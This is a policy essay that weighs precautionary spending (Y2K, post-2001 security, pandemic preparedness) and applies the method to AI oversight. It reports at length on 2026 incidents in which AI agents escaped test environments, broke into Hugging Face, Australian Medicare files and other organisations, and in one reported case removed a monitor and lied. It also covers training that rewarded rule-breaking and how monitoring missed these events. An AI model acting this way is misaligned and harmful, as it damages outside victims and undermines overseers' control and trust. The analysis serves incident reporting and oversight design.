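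Defenders replied that those countries relied less on old computers and received repaired software from suppliers elsewhere. Engineers had also found real faults, and the ones they missed sometimes harmed people. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Another fault cut off information from some American spy satellites for several hours.

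Both sides are probably right about different computers. Repairing hospital and banking systems was worthwhile, but many companies replaced equipment that would have kept working. Engineers could often tell the difference beforehand by setting the clock forward on a copy of a system and watching what failed. Nobody can run this test on a future AI model, and there is no set date by which the danger will have arrived or not. An argument about whether AI precautions were necessary could therefore last much longer.

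### Homeland security after 2001

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart added up US spending on domestic security above the level before the September 2001 attacks. This extra spending totaled more than $1 trillion over the decade and was about $75 billion a year by the end of it.

They then calculated when that spending would be worthwhile, assuming that an attack like the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 would do $100 million of damage and that the extra security reduced expected damage by 45 percent. The spending would break even only if terrorists would otherwise carry out 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

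Critics object to using a car bomb as the benchmark, since governments also feared nuclear and biological attacks. Removing a 1.5 percent yearly chance of a $5 trillion attack would be worth $75 billion a year by itself. Terrorists also adapt to security, so a government never sees the plots they gave up. Mueller and Stewart answer that their assumptions already favoured the spending, and that much of it did little against the worst attacks. The critics are right that a calculation about car bombs can't settle whether to prepare for something far worse. But officials should still have had to state how much they expected the spending to reduce risk, as the break-even method requires.

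The single total also hides large differences between measures. In an earlier study of aviation, Stewart and Mueller estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while armed air marshals cost about $180 million. American agencies value a life at $10 million, and by that standard only the doors were worth the money. A review of AI spending should likewise judge each programme separately, because one excellent programme can raise the average enough to hide a wasteful one.

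### Preparing for a pandemic before 2020

Before Covid-19, critics usually complained that governments spent too little on preparing for pandemics. In 2016 an international commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year worldwide, about 65 cents per person. It estimated that pandemics would cost an average of $60 billion a year. Governments provided only part of the recommended money.

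The International Monetary Fund later estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, enough to fund the commission's programme for about 3,000 years. Nobody can show that the programme would have stopped the pandemic. But a century of it would have cost $450 billion, so preventing a little over 3 percent of the losses from one such pandemic would have covered its cost.

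The plans that did exist were hard to judge in advance. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index rated the United States the best-prepared country in the world and Britain the second best, and both then had very large numbers of deaths from COVID-19. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, after allowing for age and missing records. The index therefore had some predictive value, but a high score didn't guarantee that leaders would act in time. Britain's official inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza.

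AI readiness scores should be read with the same caution. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined public information on 24 countries, up to the end of August 2026. Most had institutions in place, but at most seven (fewer than 30 percent) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The low scores are useful for identifying gaps to fill, but a high score would be weaker evidence of readiness, since a country can have a reporting form that nobody uses.

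### Why a successful precaution looks like waste

When swine flu reached Britain in 2009, the government spent about £1.2 billion preparing and responding. The disease turned out to be mild, and 457 people died. In an official review, Deirdre Hine called the response proportionate, while critics called it an expensive overreaction. Hine's judgement seems fairer, because ministers had to order vaccines before anyone knew how dangerous the virus was.

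A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a programme works. Suppose a disaster would have a 10 percent chance of happening each year without the programme, and the programme either prevents it completely or does nothing. An observer who considers both equally likely should raise the probability that the programme works from 50 percent to only about 53 percent after a year without a disaster, because such a year is certain if the programme works and 90 percent likely if it doesn't. If the annual chance were one in a thousand, the same increase would take about a century without a disaster.

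But a disaster immediately shows that the programme didn't prevent everything. Officials therefore get little credit for success and a lot of blame for failure. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded a president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

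But an official can also use this argument to defend a useless programme indefinitely, by claiming that the absence of attacks proves its value. Before a period without attacks begins, a government has to decide what else it will measure.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

An input is what an organisation puts into its work, an output is what it produces, and an outcome is the change in the world that people wanted.

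| | Testing institute | Company safety unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Budget, specialists, compute | Safety share, staff, access to models |
| Outputs | Models tested, flaws reported, methods published | Launches reviewed, alerts raised, delays recommended |
| Outcomes | Flaws that developers fix before anyone exploits them | Escaped agents that staff stop before they reach outsiders |

Governments announce inputs because they know them on the first day. Outputs take longer and are easy to inflate. An institute can double the number of models it tests by spending half as long on each, and a safety unit can raise more alerts by making its software oversensitive. Outcomes are what matter, but others usually contribute to them. For example, the American centre and OpenAI both deserve credit for the quick repair of ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

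Even a count of incidents can mislead. A company that starts looking for escaped agents will find more of them, so better monitoring may make its record look worse. The time between an incident and its discovery is a more useful measure, because a company can't shorten it by monitoring less.

A company can estimate how much difference a safeguard makes by replaying an old incident with the safeguard switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face attack. Its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for when it built the system. A harder test would be a surprise drill,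 in which outsiders stage 20 harmless escapes without telling the monitoring staff and publish how many the staff catch. A company could also introduce a safeguard on half of its training runs first and compare them with the other half.

Neither method can measure how well a government prevents a catastrophe that has never happened, so in such cases reviewers have to judge the process. Rost proposes asking whether an independent body can see what the overseen organisation does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. He rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI as strong on this measure. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, keeps a database of harmful events and can order a recall. Reviewers can check procedures like these before a disaster, although good procedures can still produce bad results.

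### How quickly anyone noticed the incidents of 2026

The break-ins of 2026 were an unplanned test of existing arrangements, but an incident doesn't by itself prove that those arrangements were bad. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on the theory that complex systems will eventually have severe accidents whatever their operators do, and notes that audits before release can't prevent all of them. How quickly people noticed the break-ins and told each other is fairer evidence of how good the arrangements were.

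OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, over the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face's own staff and software noticed and ended the attack two days later, with help from an openly available Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

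OpenAI worked it out four days later. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found an intrusion in its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI (2026) said publicly on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That can only refer to the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, because Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its systems a week earlier.

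The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets. Nobody seems to have been physically hurt, but an attacker with worse intentions could have done a great deal of damage with that access.

OpenAI had missed two chances to prevent its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The tool worked, but the staff on duty wrongly decided that the test did not need to stop, two weeks before the attack. OpenAI's governance framework, published that spring, already had sections on detecting, investigating and reporting safety incidents. Outside researchers from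 METR and Redwood Research could not judge the 27 June decision because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began to review old tests on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found that its models had broken into three real organisations, the first time in April. It told an outside testing partner and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. In the most serious case, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful code ran on 15 outside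 systems.

The three incidents came from 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Staff reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. Occasional spot checks would almost certainly have missed them, so only software that checks every run could have caught them quickly.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending reached non-public files behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from documents tabled in Parliament. The agent gained access early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the access by 12 August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack, and emailed the government on 10 September.

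OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for reports of security flaws, and nobody at the Australian agency responsible for Medicare saw the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the agent saw no patient records and that the deputy prime minister called the information "not particularly sensitive", so the direct harm was small. The delay was more serious, because for four weeks OpenAI had known about a flaw that anyone else could have used. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, but it could have sent a short warning on the first day and the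 details later.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who noticed first | The victim | The developer | The developer |
| From access to discovery | During the attack | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Up to 54 days |
| From the developer's discovery to telling the victim | Less than a day | 3 days | At least 29 days |
| Public announcement | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July | 24 September |

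All three discoveries go back to Hugging Face. Its staff caught the attack, which led OpenAI to identify its own agents. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI's own review uncovered the Medicare case. If Hugging Face had been as easy to fool as the other victims, all three might have stayed secret for much longer. No published account credits a government testing institute with finding any of them. The institutes test models and don't monitor what happens inside companies, so more money for testing would not have closed this gap.

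### What changed afterwards

OpenAI shut down the research model that had done most of the damage at Hugging Face and accepted slower research in return for tighter controls. It now monitors its tests and all the largest runs in which its models learn by trial and error. When a model reached the internet without permission during training in September, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, Business Today reports. This is better evidence than the replay because the incident was real and nobody had prepared for it, but it is a single case that OpenAI reported about itself.

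Monitoring doesn't remove the cause of agents' escape attempts. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking the rules of their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If that continues, the company will have to catch more and more attempts. A good outcome measure for the coming year would be the number of escape attempts per thousand runs, alongside how quickly staff catch them.

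Anthropic paused some training and moved engineers to security in August. It also promised to monitor its tests continuously and to impose stricter checks on the companies that run tests for it.

The Australian government closed the website, moved the data to a safer system and set up a taskforce, which is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. It is also examining its own systems' failure to detect the breach before OpenAI's email, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

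The duty to tell victims has changed less. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary plan for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, along with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) note in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also has a new process for reporting safety problems internally. That might have helped in May, when one team had seen the warning signs and the company carried on. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that in October an OpenAI executive admitted the company should have told Australia much sooner, and still would not commit to a deadline. He said that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know immediately.

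Governments can get both an early warning and a full account of an incident. European cyber security law already requires important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. Under such a rule, the government would have received a warning about the Medicare case by 13 August.

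Existing AI rules would have missed much of what happened in 2026. The EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, The Next Web notes, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack never was. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that an earlier case, in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own material, did not clearly fit any category in the EU's code of practice. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that a US Senate bill would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report incidents within 72 hours, but only if they pose an acute risk to national security. An incident involving a website of Australian health statistics would probably not qualify.

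A reporting duty should therefore depend on what an agent did, whether or not the company sells the model. Investigators also need records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep information such as the tools an agent used and its written reasoning, and give it to investigators on request. The head of Hugging Face wants companies to publish such records. More people could then learn from them, but attackers could learn from some of them too, so it seems safer to publish a summary and give investigators the full records.

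### Three responses put to the test

People who disagree about the danger can still use the same test. In the table, the "high" answers come from someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 5 percent, and the "low" answers from someone who puts it at 0.01 percent.

| Step | Britain's extra £120 million for testing | The US centre's $10 million a year | OpenAI's training pauses |
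| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | High: prevent a catastrophe. Low: make ordinary cyberattacks rarer. | High: prevent a catastrophe. Low: give the government reliable facts about AI products. | High: keep control of a dangerous model. Low: repair a faulty test system. |
| Suitability | High: only partly, since developers can refuse access. Low: yes, if they fix the flaws. | High: poor, with so few staff. Low: good enough for a few important tests. | High: yes, if safety work fills the time. Low: yes, for the runs that went wrong. |
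| Necessity | High: yes, and so is a law. Low: yes, if private testers can't do the same work. | High: yes, but it is far too little. Low: yes, because private testers can't see secret intelligence. | High: yes, for all the most capable models. Low: no, stopping the affected runs would do. |
| Balance | High: very cheap for what is at stake. Low: worthwhile if it prevents one large attack. | High: fails, because the government is doing too little. Low: good value. | High: a few weeks' delay costs little. Low: too costly for runs that caused no trouble. |
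| Where they agree | Report which flaws developers fixed as a result. | Let the centre publish its assessments. | Repair the fault before restarting, and say what has to be true before a pause ends. |

The two people agree most about Britain's £120 million. In 2017 a computer virus called WannaCry cost the National Health Service an estimated £92 million, so the money pays for itself if it prevents one attack about a third larger. The person with the low estimate can accept that without believing in a catastrophe. They would disagree about the next £1 billion, because ordinary cyberattacks alone might not justify it.

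People who think the risk is low and people who think it is high disagree more about the size of the American centre than about its usefulness. The first group may be content with $10 million, while the second would apply the German rule against doing too little. But both are worse off if the centre can't publish its assessments of models. The Vanguard USA reports that in October the centre did issue ten voluntary practices, together with two security agencies, for handling incidents during training and tests. These are useful, but their effect will depend on whether companies follow them. The centre could ask companies whether they do and publish the answers.

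Someone who thinks the risk is low and someone who thinks it is high would disagree most about OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI has not said how much the pauses cost or how many of the paused runs had shown any problem. If only 2 runs in 50 had, the first person would have a strong case that stopping all 50 was unnecessary. The second could answer that OpenAI didn't know which runs were safe until it had checked them. Both would have reason to support better monitoring, because a company that can quickly tell which runs have gone wrong can pause fewer runs.
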